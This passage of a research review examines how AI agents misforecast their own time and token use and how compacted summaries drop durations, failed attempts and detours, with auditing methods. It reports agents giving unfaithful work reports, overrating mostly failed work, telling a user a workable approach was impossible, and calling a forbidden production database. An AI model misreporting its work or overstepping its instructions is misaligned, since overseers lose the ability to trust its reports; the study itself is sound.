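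The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of 1.25 million input tokens, so the models could have anchored on it. Bai and colleagues removed the example and retested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, since most of the other models stopped following the instructions without it. The correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, and the underestimates got worse, so if anything the example had been raising the forecasts towards the true values.

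Input tokens are hard to forecast because the harness resends the whole history at every call, so the same text counts as input many times. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for predicting token use, states that if a stretch of work adds *g* tokens to the context and *n* calls follow, the added text accounts for *n* × *g* input tokens across those calls. A 3,000-token test report followed by 40 calls therefore adds 120,000 input tokens.

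Suppose the context starts at *L* tokens and grows by *g* at every call. Without compaction, the total input over *K* calls is:

> K · L + g · K(K − 1) / 2

If an agent's context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call, and each call rereads the whole context, the agent reads 480,000 tokens over 20 calls and 1.76 million over 40, almost four times as many. The 40-call history contains only about 85,000 tokens of distinct text, so if the agent forecasts by adding up what it expects to read and write, its forecast could be too low by a factor of 20.

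The bill grows a little more slowly than that, because providers charge much less for recently processed text that they have cached. But Bai and colleagues looked at Sonnet 4.5 in detail and found that these cheap repeated reads were still the largest part of the cost. An auditor should therefore check whether a token forecast includes them.

Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Across the four attempts at an issue, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest. If that variation is roughly log-normal, a forecaster who knew every issue's median would still have a typical deviation of about 1.3. Runtimes may vary more, because serving speed changes too, but variation as large as that in token counts would explain only a small part of the deviations of 2.6 to 3.8 in the forecasts of minutes.

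Ouyang and colleagues repeated the self-forecasting test with newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts missed by 152,000 tokens on average. A statistical predictor trained on logs of other runs missed by 144,000, so it may not be possible to predict token use much better before a run starts. GPT-5.4 was also overconfident. On a group of tasks that it ran repeatedly, its 90% confidence ranges contained the actual total 52.7% of the time. These figures don't separate overestimates from underestimates, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 guesses low as the older models did.

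The gap widened once the runs were under way. The predictor's forecasts of the tokens still needed were off by 80,000 on average and GPT-5.4's by 126,000, so the predictor made better use of the evidence from the agent's run than the agent did.

### Forecasts of the remaining budget

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts throughout each task. They tested five models in four environments: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that require several searches, SWE-bench, and a simulated business that manages a warehouse. The first three had token budgets, while the warehouse had budgets for money, storage space and simulated weeks.

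The researchers first let each agent work without a budget and saved the log. Then, for every turn except the last, they showed the same model the log up to that point, with a summary of what it had used so far. The model had to give a range for what it would still need, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within a stated budget. The researchers collected these forecasts afterwards, so the tokens spent on forecasting didn't count towards the task. Anyone with saved logs could also use this method without running the tasks again.

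Forecast ranges that missed the true value were more often too low than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of the work. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true value 44% of the time, and Qwen3-235B's 6.5%. Models that did worse in an environment tended to be more optimistic there.

The models were slow to predict failure. After using 60% of the budget in runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The warnings were still useful, because stopping each run at its first forecast of "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

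Part of the optimism may come from how Lin and colleagues asked the question. A model that predicts it can finish has to give a range that fits within the budget. For SWE-bench, they set the budget at a median for each group of runs, so presumably about half the runs went over it. In those runs the right answer was "impossible", and any range that fit the budget was too low. In the SWE-bench prompt, they also told models to consider "one or two repair iterations", which could have discouraged them from allowing for more.

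These problems probably don't explain all of the underestimation. In a pilot with Sokoban and the search questions, the researchers asked for a single number at the start of the task, and all five models still guessed too low more often than too high.

The warehouse forecasts don't contradict the forecasts in minutes, even though one of the warehouse budgets was a number of weeks. Those weeks are simulated, and each one passes when the agent makes its next business decisions, however long the model takes to generate them.

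### Why minutes come out high and tokens low

Models may overestimate how long they will take because they learn how long tasks take people and use those durations for themselves. Garikaparthi favours this explanation, which would account for a model forecasting several minutes for a job it finishes in one. It also fits GPT-5's results. When GPT-5 reasoned for longer, its actual times moved closer to human ones, and its median overestimate fell from 7.8-fold at the minimal reasoning setting to 3.8-fold at the high setting.

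Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether the models' time estimates depend on who does the task. In 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by only about 10%, so the difference wasn't just sensitivity to wording.

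The models were therefore not just reporting human durations as their own, but they could still be starting from human durations and reducing them too little. On short tasks, neither model forecast that it would be faster than a person, while on the longest tasks they forecast that they would be roughly ten times faster. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Forecasts in the same early study were also more accurate for long tasks than for short ones, as one would expect if the models reduce human durations too little on short tasks. This explanation is still conjecture, because nobody has traced how a model arrives at its forecast.

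This explanation doesn't easily account for the small open models, which mostly guessed too low. Qwen3-8B guessed even lower when it had to reason before answering, with its median ratio falling from 0.78 to 0.59, apparently because its guesses didn't include the time the extra reasoning would take. A model that lacks accurate information about its own speed can guess too high or too low.

Repeated reading of the history can make agents' underestimates of token use much bigger, but something else must also contribute to them. Each rereading adds to the input count, which would explain why forecasts of input tokens were worse than forecasts of output tokens. But the models that Bai and colleagues tested also underestimated their output tokens, which are counted only once. Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens in each turn, and the forecasts were still too low.

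The studies also used different models, tasks and prompts, and none asked the same agent to forecast both minutes and tokens for the same run. GPT-5 overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's experiment and underestimated its tokens in the one by Bai and colleagues, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The tasks could still matter, since one experiment used single responses and the other used long software repairs. A forecaster whose guesses stay near the middle of the range will overestimate small jobs and underestimate big ones, as OLMo did. The three newest agents don't fit that pattern well, because their forecasts in minutes grew almost in proportion to the runtimes.

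Both errors could also come from the same forecast. A task's duration is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. An agent might imagine a smooth job with too few steps, but also assume that each step takes as long as it would take a person. Suppose it expects 10 steps of a minute and a half each, and the job actually takes 30 steps of 12 seconds:

> Forecast: 10 × 1.5 = 15 minutes
>
> Actual: 30 × 0.2 = 6 minutes

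The agent's forecast in minutes is 2.5 times too high, although it expected only a third of the actual steps. Its token forecast would be too low, and repeated reading would put it even further below the actual count. Agents would then be underestimating the work much as people do, but overestimating the time per step would hide this.

This too is conjecture, but it would be easy to test. Before each task, a researcher could ask the agent to forecast how many steps, tokens and minutes it will need, then compare all three forecasts with the log. If the step forecasts were accurate, the explanation would be wrong.

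### How a shortened record could improve a forecast

An agent that overestimates how many minutes a task will take doesn't show the human planning fallacy, so a shortened record has no underestimate to explain. The shortened record could still be lowering the forecast, but only a comparison with the baseline would show that.

On a typical job, Sol forecasts 15 minutes and takes 6. Suppose its harness adds a note about a similar job but omits the failed attempts, and Sol now forecasts 8 minutes. The note is misleading, but it makes the forecast more accurate. If the note also lowers a token forecast that was already too low, it makes that forecast less accurate. An auditor who checked only accuracy would approve the note based on minutes but reject it based on tokens.

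The note would also not improve every forecast of minutes, because about a third of Fable's and Astra's forecasts were not too high, and lowering those would usually make them worse.

The improvement could also disappear when a developer corrects the agent's general bias. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three reduces the forecast without the note from 15 minutes to 5, which is about right for a six-minute job. The forecast with the note drops from 8 minutes to less than 3, which is too low.

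## Checking whether a record preserves time and effort

An auditor uses the run log to work out how long the episode took, then checks the record for evidence of that duration. The record may preserve the duration, omit it or contain a wrong one.

### Time evidence in a run log

Every log that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained some evidence of time: durations printed by tools, dates and times, or the model's remarks about how long a step should take.

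Dates and times are the most useful details in a record, because those in an early file listing and a late one show how much time passed between them. But an agent may first check the clock long after it starts. Fable 5.1, asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, reasoned for ten minutes before it checked the clock, then answered five minutes later. A duration counted from that reading would leave out two-thirds of the run, so the start time should come from the harness or an external timer.

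The durations that tools print cover only the tools' own running time. According to *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier write-up of the same project, more than 80% of the wall-clock time in runs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 was spent thinking and generating text. Adding up the test times in the logs of those runs would miss most of the time spent.

A remark such as "this should take about ten minutes" is a forecast and shouldn't count as a measurement, but a summarizing model could turn it into a statement that the step took ten minutes.

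If a log has no usable times, an auditor can count its events instead. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of visible events correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code but only 0.52 in Codex, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale. Squaring these correlations shows that event count accounts for about 83% of the variation in log runtime in Claude Code and 27% in Codex. The agents' own estimates after the run correlated slightly less with runtime, at 0.86 and 0.48.

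It isn't clear whether those estimates contain any information that transcript length doesn't. In the earlier write-up, they still correlated with runtime at 0.4 after controlling for transcript length, but according to the later paper, its correlations don't settle the question.

To convert a count of events into minutes, an auditor needs a typical time per event from the same model in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, so a time per event from one would be badly wrong in the other.

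Elapsed time can also overstate effort. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 runs in which they asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set time, and in 14 the agent appeared to finish and then slept. The record should give working time as well as elapsed time, as it should for a session left idle overnight.

### Estimating a finished run with and without time cues

To find out how much agents depend on these cues, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long their own finished runs had taken. They used 23 tasks: ten that involved reproducing published research, ten graduate-level science questions and three jobs in a computer terminal. Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra had each done all of them without a time limit. The researchers then collected two independent answers per run in each of five conditions:

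| Condition | What the agent could see | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session | The usual ones, plus one that gives the elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the finished session | The usual ones |
| Context-only | A copy of the finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the log, including the model's reasoning | None |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without time cues or encrypted reasoning | None |

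With the clock tool, the estimates were almost exact. Typical deviation changed little between Native, Context-only and Replay, so agents didn't need their tools or harness as long as the text contained time cues. Removing the cues raised Sol's typical deviation from 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. For a 60-minute job, a deviation of 1.07 means an estimate of 56 or 64 minutes, while 5.38 means an estimate of 11 minutes or more than five hours.

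Most of Sol's and Astra's deviation came from the short science questions. Without them, the scrubbed deviations were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. If every answer counted equally, these figures imply that Sol's estimates for the science questions were typically off by a factor of about 24.

Time cues may not be the whole reason, because the scrubbed transcripts also lacked the encrypted reasoning, and reasoning is most of the work on a science question. They may have contained little more than the question and the answer. The experiment didn't remove time cues and reasoning separately, so we can't tell which mattered more. On the other tasks, the scrubbed transcripts still contained the sequence of actions, which seems to have been enough for a rough estimate.

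The paper doesn't report whether the scrubbed estimates were too short or too long, which matters for the hypothesis about records. Typical deviation treats both errors alike. If a science question took two minutes, an estimate off by a factor of 24 could be either 5 seconds or 48 minutes. A few seconds would be an understandable guess from a nearly empty transcript, and it would fit the idea that a thin record makes work look quick. But in the earlier write-up, older models often overestimated how long they had worked when they gave the estimate in the same turn as the task.

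The paper also describes the runs inconsistently. Its introduction says the short questions were padded to a requested time, but its account of the experiment says the runs had no requested duration. Padding would have made a run last much longer than its visible work required, so an estimate based on that work would tend to be too short.

The agents differed in whether they would guess. In the scrubbed condition, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies and Fable gave none in 8, so the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Sol always gave a number, and its numbers were the least accurate. Anyone repeating this test on their own records should accept "I can't tell" as an answer and count those replies separately, because a forced guess hides that the model noticed information was missing.

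An auditor can adapt the method by giving one fresh session the full log and another only the record, then asking both how long the episode took. If only the first answer is close, the record has lost information the model could have used. Estimates from a real note may be less accurate than those from a scrubbed transcript, since a note usually omits most of the actions as well as the times.

### Estimates from the task and the response alone

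In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi asked models after each task to estimate how long their response had taken, showing them only the task description and the response, with no timing information. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B came close on average, with 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but its estimates didn't correlate with the actual times, so the close average was probably a coincidence.

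Both models overestimated how long some of the six multi-step tasks had taken and underestimated others. GPT-5 overestimated five of the six, by factors of 4.4 to 28. It took 67 seconds to clean up some old code, and its estimate works out to about half an hour. It estimated about 30 seconds for the sixth task, building a command-line tool, which had taken 75. GPT-4o overestimated its two shortest runs, by factors of 1.2 and 2.5. Its other four runs lasted just over ten minutes each, and it estimated them at roughly 6 to 30 seconds.

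GPT-4o was more accurate before it started than after it finished. Its typical deviation was about 3.6 for forecasts and about 13 for estimates afterwards. GPT-5's fell slightly, from about 9 to about 7. These are rough figures from six tasks, but they show that a finished response doesn't necessarily help a model judge how long the work took.

GPT-4o's four long runs are the clearest case of a model underestimating how long work took when given only the result. They are also unusual, because a time limit probably stopped them and they may have produced little in ten minutes of work. GPT-5 was given the same kind of record and its estimates were mostly too high, which is evidence against a general rule that models underestimate time when given only the result.

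### What harnesses tell a model to keep

Whether a summary includes a duration depends partly on the prompt that the harness gives the summarizing model. The *Compaction Reference* for Pi, an open-source coding harness, gives its summary format. *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025) reproduces the Codex and OpenCode prompts from their public code, along with a Claude Code prompt that users had extracted. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the Claude Code prompt, and any of the prompts may have changed since.

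| Harness | What the prompt calls for | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | Goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps, critical context | Official documentation |
| Codex | Progress and key decisions, constraints and preferences, remaining work, critical data | Public code |
| OpenCode | Work done and under way, files being changed, next steps, user requests, technical decisions | Public code |
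| Claude Code | Work done and under way, files involved, next steps, user requests | Extracted by users |

None of these prompts calls for elapsed time, token use or the number of attempts. Anthropic's list of information for Claude Code's memory notes doesn't include them either.

Summarizing a record can remove even the order and number of steps. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* that it can turn an ordered series of actions and results into a description of past progress and future plans. Their concern is that agents lose their place in a task, but this change also removes evidence of how long the task took. A reader can tell from 45 steps in a row that a job was long, but a list of completed items looks much the same whether the work took ten minutes or three hours.

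A model may also be unable to report a duration when asked. Before summarizing, Pi converts the conversation to plain text, leaves out the model's reasoning and cuts each tool result to its first 2,000 characters. Test programs often print their total time on the last line, so cutting a long test report would remove it. The documented text format has no message timestamps either. Adding "state how long this took" to the prompt could therefore lead the model to make up a number.

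Pi stores some useful figures next to the summary, including the time of the compaction and the number of tokens in the context just before it. The total number of tokens the agent used can be more than ten times higher, because the agent rereads the history on each call.

*Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026) explains that a custom summary prompt works only when Codex compacts on the user's own machine. With OpenAI's hosted models, compaction happens on OpenAI's servers and Codex ignores the prompt. The result is encrypted, so the auditor has to rely on the log.

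Some compaction methods shorten the history by rule, without using a model to summarize it. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) describe their own method, transparent-compact-pi, which drops tool outputs and reasoning but keeps a short signature of every tool call, in the original order. As with masking, an auditor can still count the calls. Another Pi extension, pi-vcc, keeps one line per call, but only for the most recent part of the history it compacts, so a count from its record would be too low.

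An agent may also be able to look up what a summary omits. After a compaction, Claude Code gives the agent the location of the full transcript. But agents don't always look up what's missing. When Woolford and Suzuki gave agents a tool for searching the full history, agents used it in 26 of 35 runs when the compacted text included an explanation of what was missing, and in 16 of 35 when it didn't. An auditor should therefore note separately what the record contains and what the agent could find elsewhere.

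### A log and its summary side by side

Take the import bug again, with invented times and a summary in Pi's format:

| Time | Run log | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The developer's instruction arrives and the agent starts reading code | Goal: fix the import error that stops the tests |
| 09:12 | The agent corrects the import path | Modified files: the file with the import |
| 09:18 | Tests fail | |
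| 09:34 | The agent has installed an older library, and another module fails | |
| 09:51 | The agent has rearranged the package, caused a circular import and undone the change | |
| 09:57 | The agent deletes a leftover module from the build folder | Done: removed the leftover module |
| 10:00 | Tests pass after running for three minutes | Done: tests pass |

The auditor needs three figures. The actual duration, calculated from the first and last times in the log, is 60 minutes. The recorded duration is the one given in the summary, but this summary doesn't give one. The inferable duration is what a careful reader could work out from the remaining evidence.

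A reader can't reliably infer from this summary alone how long the task took. Someone who imagined only the steps that led directly to the fix would estimate about 14 minutes. An auditor with access to the project and Pi's stored data could make a better estimate. If the edited file is dated 09:12 and Pi compacted the session at 10:01, the 49 minutes between them rule out a 14-minute job.

A different record of the same hour might omit the times but keep all 45 events. If this agent has averaged 1.2 minutes per event in the same harness, a reader can estimate that the job took about 54 minutes. Neither record includes a duration, but the second still shows that the job was long.

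The auditor can do the same for effort. The log shows four rounds of editing and testing, and the harness can usually supply the token count. The summary includes neither number, so a reader would probably assume one round.

### Missing durations and false ones

If the summary also included the words "quick fix, about 15 minutes", the record would contain a false duration. With no duration in the record, the agent in the next session has to rely on its general knowledge, and it may recognize that it doesn't know, as Astra often did with the scrubbed transcripts. A false duration looks like a measurement, so the agent has less reason to question it.

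Agents may also pass such numbers on to one another. *your agents are not time aware* looked at AI Village, a project in which several agents work together on computers. After an agent had seen another's estimate of elapsed time, its next guess was within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one exchange, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work after 74 minutes. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it. That error was small, but agents could copy a large one in the same way.

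Woolford and Suzuki observed something similar with a technical claim when they restarted a coding session 35 times from just before its first compaction, using Pi's default summary. The agent had already worked out how an extension could change what Pi copies to the clipboard, but 26 of the 35 summaries contained the unqualified claim that this was impossible. Agents tended to accept the claim, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that it couldn't be done. Twelve agents questioned a particular claim in their summary, but almost always one they could check by running a test.

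An agent can't check a past duration that way, because rerunning the job would only show how long it takes the second time. Without the log or some dates, the agent may be unable to detect a false duration. This is an inference from technical claims to durations. Even for the technical claim, the summary's wording had no clear link to whether the agent went back to its original plan.

An auditor who finds a duration in a record should look for its source in the log. If the log's timestamps support the figure, the auditor should then check how much of the work it covers. After several compactions, "35 minutes" might cover only the work since the last compaction. If the recorded duration is 15 minutes and the only similar figure in the log is the model's remark that the job should take 15 minutes, the recorded duration is a forecast.

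An auditor should also count missing durations separately from wrong ones. Suppose that of 20 notes on 60-minute jobs, fourteen give no duration, four give 60 minutes and two give 15. Scoring the fourteen as zero would make the notes look far more misleading than they are, since those fourteen make no claim about time. Of the other six, four are exactly right and two are too low by a factor of four. Their geometric mean of recorded over actual duration is 0.63, which looks like a moderate bias across all six. Multiplying all six by a constant to correct it would make the four accurate durations wrong, so the auditor should list the durations individually.

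## Checking whether a record preserves failures and detours

A record can give the right duration and still misrepresent the work. Suppose the note on the import bug read "fixed the import bug, 60 minutes, tests pass". The agent in the next session could assume that most of the hour went on reading a large codebase and that the first fix worked. If the note also described the three failed attempts, the agent might forecast a wider range of times and a lower chance of success, and it could avoid repeating those fixes.

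### Counting the detours that a record keeps

To find out whether a record makes work look smoother than it was, an auditor first has to list what went wrong in the run log. Five kinds of event count as detours:

- A failed attempt is a change or approach that the agent tried and that a check then showed not to work.
- A retry is the same action repeated after an error, with no real change.
- A reversal is the agent undoing its own earlier work.
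- A blocker is something outside the agent's control that stopped it, such as a missing permission.
- An open doubt is a question that the agent raised and hadn't settled when it stopped.

Detour retention is the share of these events that the record still includes. A low share can simply mean that the record is short, so the auditor should calculate the same share for the steps that led to the result. A record that includes 20% of both is just short, but one that includes 20% of the detours and 80% of the successful steps makes the work look smoother than it was.

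The scoring takes four steps:

1. List the detours and the successful steps from the log before reading the record, so that the record's wording doesn't influence the list.
2. Mark each one as mentioned, vaguely mentioned or missing. "After some trouble" is vague, since a reader can't tell one failed attempt from ten.
3. For each detour that the record mentions, check whether it gives the right status. A problem that the agent solved shouldn't appear as unsolved, or the reverse.
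4. List any difficulties in the record that the log doesn't support.

In the import bug example, suppose the agent also wrote in the log that it wasn't sure whether the project still needed the older library. The original note was "fixed the import bug, tests pass". A longer note might read, "Removed a leftover module from the build folder, tests pass. Correcting the import path didn't help. The package can't be rearranged."

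| Event in the run log | Minutes | One-line note | Longer note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt: corrected the import path | 13 | Missing | Mentioned |
| Failed attempt: installed an older library | 16 | Missing | Missing |
| Failed attempt: rearranged the package | 17, with the reversal | Missing | Mentioned, but overstated |
| Reversal: undid the rearrangement | | Missing | Missing |
| Open doubt: is the older library still needed? | | Missing | Missing |
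| Successful step: deleted the leftover module | 6 | Vague | Mentioned |
| Successful step: tests passed | 3 | Mentioned | Mentioned |

The one-line note keeps none of the five detours. The longer note keeps two of the five and both successful steps, so it still makes the job look smoother than it was. It also overstates one failure. In the log, one rearrangement caused a circular import, but the note implies that every rearrangement would, which could lead a later agent to avoid an approach that works.

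Weighting failed attempts by how long they took makes the check more useful for forecasts of time. The longer note covers 30 of the 46 minutes spent on failed attempts, or 65%. Without weighting, a record could score well if it mentioned three mistyped commands but left out a dead end that took half the session.

Some events are hard to score. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) faced this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which compares agents' reports of their work with the logs. They called a claim unfaithful only if the log contradicted it or it went beyond what the log established, and left it unresolved if the log couldn't settle the matter. Two of them independently classified the unfaithful claims, and their agreement averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor should therefore expect some disagreement even between careful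 scorers.

A model can do part of this work if it has a checklist. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims in a report, it found 60% of those the researchers had identified. A detector built on the same model to check for specific kinds of error found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. To look for missing detours, an auditor would have to reverse the check, starting from each detour in the log and searching the record for it.

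The available studies measure the quality of summaries, how agents behave after compaction, and false claims in reports. None of them calculates detour retention, so applying their results to smoothing takes some inference.

### How detours drop out of a record

A harness can remove failures from the record by folding a subtask into its outcome, as in the Context-Folding method that Colaco and Lahjouji cover. Suppose the agent opens a separate branch to find out why the tests fail, tries three fixes there, finds the leftover module and returns one sentence about it. The main history now contains a single successful step. Nothing in that history is false, but any summary based on it will leave out the three attempts.

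The project's files can't make up for a record that omits failures and detours. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompAct-Bench*, a test of how well agents continue from a summary, that files can preserve progress on a coding task even when the agent loses its history. The summary has to include whatever the files can't show, such as rejected alternatives. An agent that undoes a change restores the files to their earlier state, so the reversal may leave no trace outside the log.

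Whether a summary preserves failures also depends on the summarizing prompt. The prompts in Pi, Codex and OpenCode focus on progress and next steps and don't list failed attempts as something to include, although a model could mention them under decisions or critical context. Failures the agent has already dealt with fit these prompts especially badly, because they are neither progress nor remaining work.

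Other prompts do include instructions to record failures. Some versions of Claude Code's prompt have a section on errors and how the agent fixed them. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize their own history as part of learning to complete coding tasks. Their prompt requires the errors encountered, how the agent addressed them, and the exact error text where it matters for continuing. They tested how faithful the summaries were on 79 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 read the log from before and after each compaction and scored the summary from 0 to 5 in five areas, citing evidence for each score. They repeated every evaluation three times.

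| What the judge scored | Model trained without compaction | Model trained with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |

Both models used compaction during the test. In the rubric, a 3 means usable with clear defects and a 4 means high quality, so the summaries preserved failures imperfectly. But they didn't do worse on failures than on everything else. The model trained without compaction scored higher on failures than on the current state or the next steps, which one would not expect if summaries dropped failures first.

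These scores can't replace a count. The judge looked for failures that mattered for continuing the task, so a summary could leave out an abandoned approach and still score well. That omission could make the summary a poor basis for forecasting the next task, even if it is excellent for finishing the current one.

Training with compaction improved the score for failures by 0.10, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for requirements, current state and next steps. The only reward was for completing the task, which may do little to teach a model to record mistakes it has already moved past. This explanation is a guess, because the differences are small and even the 0.22-point improvement in the overall score has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42.

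### Repeated summaries

An agent on a long job may compact its history several times. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each pass can only discard more of the original information. If each pass kept 80% of the remaining detours, about half would survive three passes. Once a detour is dropped from the history, the agent can recover it only by checking the log or running into it again.

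Du calls this summarization drift and writes that the agent ends up with a "sanitized, generic version of history". Du's evidence is an example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After three rounds of summarizing, it has lost an instruction never to call the production database directly, and it does so. Du says users have reported similar problems with deployed systems, but gives no measurements. The example also shows the loss of a rare instruction, whereas "sanitized" suggests that the unpleasant parts disappear first.

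Colaco and Lahjouji observe that researchers almost never measure repeated compaction, and they ran a small experiment. A model read a long document containing twelve scattered facts, taking it in pieces and compacting its memory at intervals. When each new summary overwrote the old memory, the model later recalled 33% to 56% of the facts, and it recalled the fewest when it compacted most often. When it kept the pieces in an archive and looked them up, it recalled about 95%.

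The measured loss is large, but the model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny compared with the models behind current coding agents. The facts were also arbitrary pairs of names and values, not failures or successes, so the experiment can't show whether repeated summarizing removes one faster than the other. To test that, a researcher could take logs with equal numbers of failed attempts and successful steps, summarize them several times and count how many of each remain.

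### What agents do after a compaction

If a summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it, which would affect the task's actual duration as well as the forecast. An agent that reads only the one-line note might install the older library in the sister project and lose another 16 minutes.

Min and colleagues studied how agents behave after compaction in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by sending commands. The agent can look up most information again, so if it behaves worse after a compaction, permanent loss of facts is unlikely to be the whole reason. The same model, MiniMax-M3, did the tasks and wrote the summaries.

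In the first of three tests, the researchers went back to the last decision before each run ended. They showed the model the same situation with a summary, a truncated history containing only the most recent steps, or the full history, and sampled ten next actions for each version. Under the tightest limit on context, the model ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 77.2% with the truncated history and 66.6% with the full history.

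These agents carried on more often, although a summary that made the work look finished should have led them to stop more readily. The summaries therefore seem to have obscured the successes too. The agents may have lost track of what had already worked, or failed to use the information they had.

The second test measured how much recent events still affected the model's actions after a summary replaced them. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions from the model for each version of the history and compared them with the actions it chose given the full history. The divergence, where 0 means no difference, was 0.149 when the model saw an older summary followed by the recent events word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered those events, and 0.289 when the recent events were missing. Summarizing the events therefore preserved about 40% of the benefit of keeping them in full.

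For the third test, the researchers restored the apps to their state at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with or without the new summary. The summary led to about 0.11 more blocked or failed actions per continuation at the first step. It also led the agent to repeat more of its earlier commands, particularly from the second step on.

These results are consistent with summaries leaving out failures, because an agent that doesn't know a command failed has a reason to try it again. But the researchers didn't count the failures in the summaries, and they couldn't tell whether the cause was missing information, a distorted account of progress, or poor use of what the summaries did contain.

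Chen and colleagues compared summaries with the histories they replaced. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. For each task, they stopped one successful run partway through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from that summary with as many actions as the original run had left. On average it finished 56.7% of the tasks, and with the best summarizing model it finished 68.5%. Some failures may have come from the strict limit on actions, since a second run can take a longer route for reasons unrelated to the summary.

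The researchers looked for several kinds of error in the summaries from failed runs. The one closest to losing a doubt was premature commitment, such as presenting an unresolved hypothesis as established, which appeared in 57% of the runs that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of actions. Agents repeated completed work 18 percentage points more often when the summary left out critical information than when it didn't. The researchers annotated only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often summaries in general contain such errors.

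### When a summary invents an obstacle

A summary can also make work look harder than it was. In the clipboard session that Woolford and Suzuki restarted, the agent had to remove stray line breaks from text copied with the mouse. It first doubted that an extension could change Pi's copy function, then found a way and settled on that plan. However, 26 of Pi's 35 default summaries wrongly ruled the plan out. In the original session, the harness compacted the history before the agent had written any of the extension. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

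The researchers also tried two other compaction methods, 35 times each, and no compaction, then checked whether the finished code followed the original plan. Model instances scored each run without knowing which method it had used.

| Method | Runs that followed the original plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| transparent-compact-pi, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word | 24 of 35 |
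| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which keeps only a recent stretch of messages | 12 of 35 |

Even the nine default summaries that didn't rule out the plan contained something negative about changing the copy function. The agent had written its solution in its private reasoning, which Pi leaves out, so the summarizing model received the investigation without its conclusion and generated a wrong one.

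Six of the uncompacted agents raised the doubts again, but all six resolved them, usually within a step or two. After compaction, agents could easily come to the same doubts by reading Pi's code, but they didn't always find the answer. This is why the scoring procedure checks the status of each detour. A simple count would give full marks to a summary that mentions a doubt but leaves out its resolution.

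The effect was stronger with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. All 20 of its default summaries described the unfinished session as a finished investigation, and 16 included the incorrect conclusion that there was no supported way to change the copy function. None of the 20 runs followed the original plan, whereas 14 of 20 did with a version of transparent-compact-pi that couldn't recover the agent's earlier reasoning.

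The effect of such a record on a forecast is hard to predict. An agent that believes the direct approach is impossible might allow more time for a workaround, or less if the workaround sounds easy. In the experiment, losing the plan didn't make the work much longer. The median run took 40 minutes with Pi's default summary and 35 with transparent-compact-pi, although the researchers stopped a few runs at 90 minutes.

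Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had already caused a problem in it, so their results can't show how often summaries invent obstacles. Other studies suggest this case isn't unique. Li and colleagues describe a summary that reported an old database failure as the current state of the tests, even though a later run had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes removing summary entries that no tool output supports. It reports that in 22 of 35 failed runs, the agent went wrong by acting on such an entry.

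An auditor should report omitted failures and detours separately from invented ones. A record that leaves out two real failures and adds two imaginary ones has the right total but contains four errors.

### Agents that think they succeeded

An agent can't record a failure it hasn't noticed. In preliminary studies for AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rate their own work on ProgramBench from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with the share of hidden tests the work passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points. Their ratings had little relation to how well they did on each task, and they often gave themselves about 80 even when the work had mostly failed.

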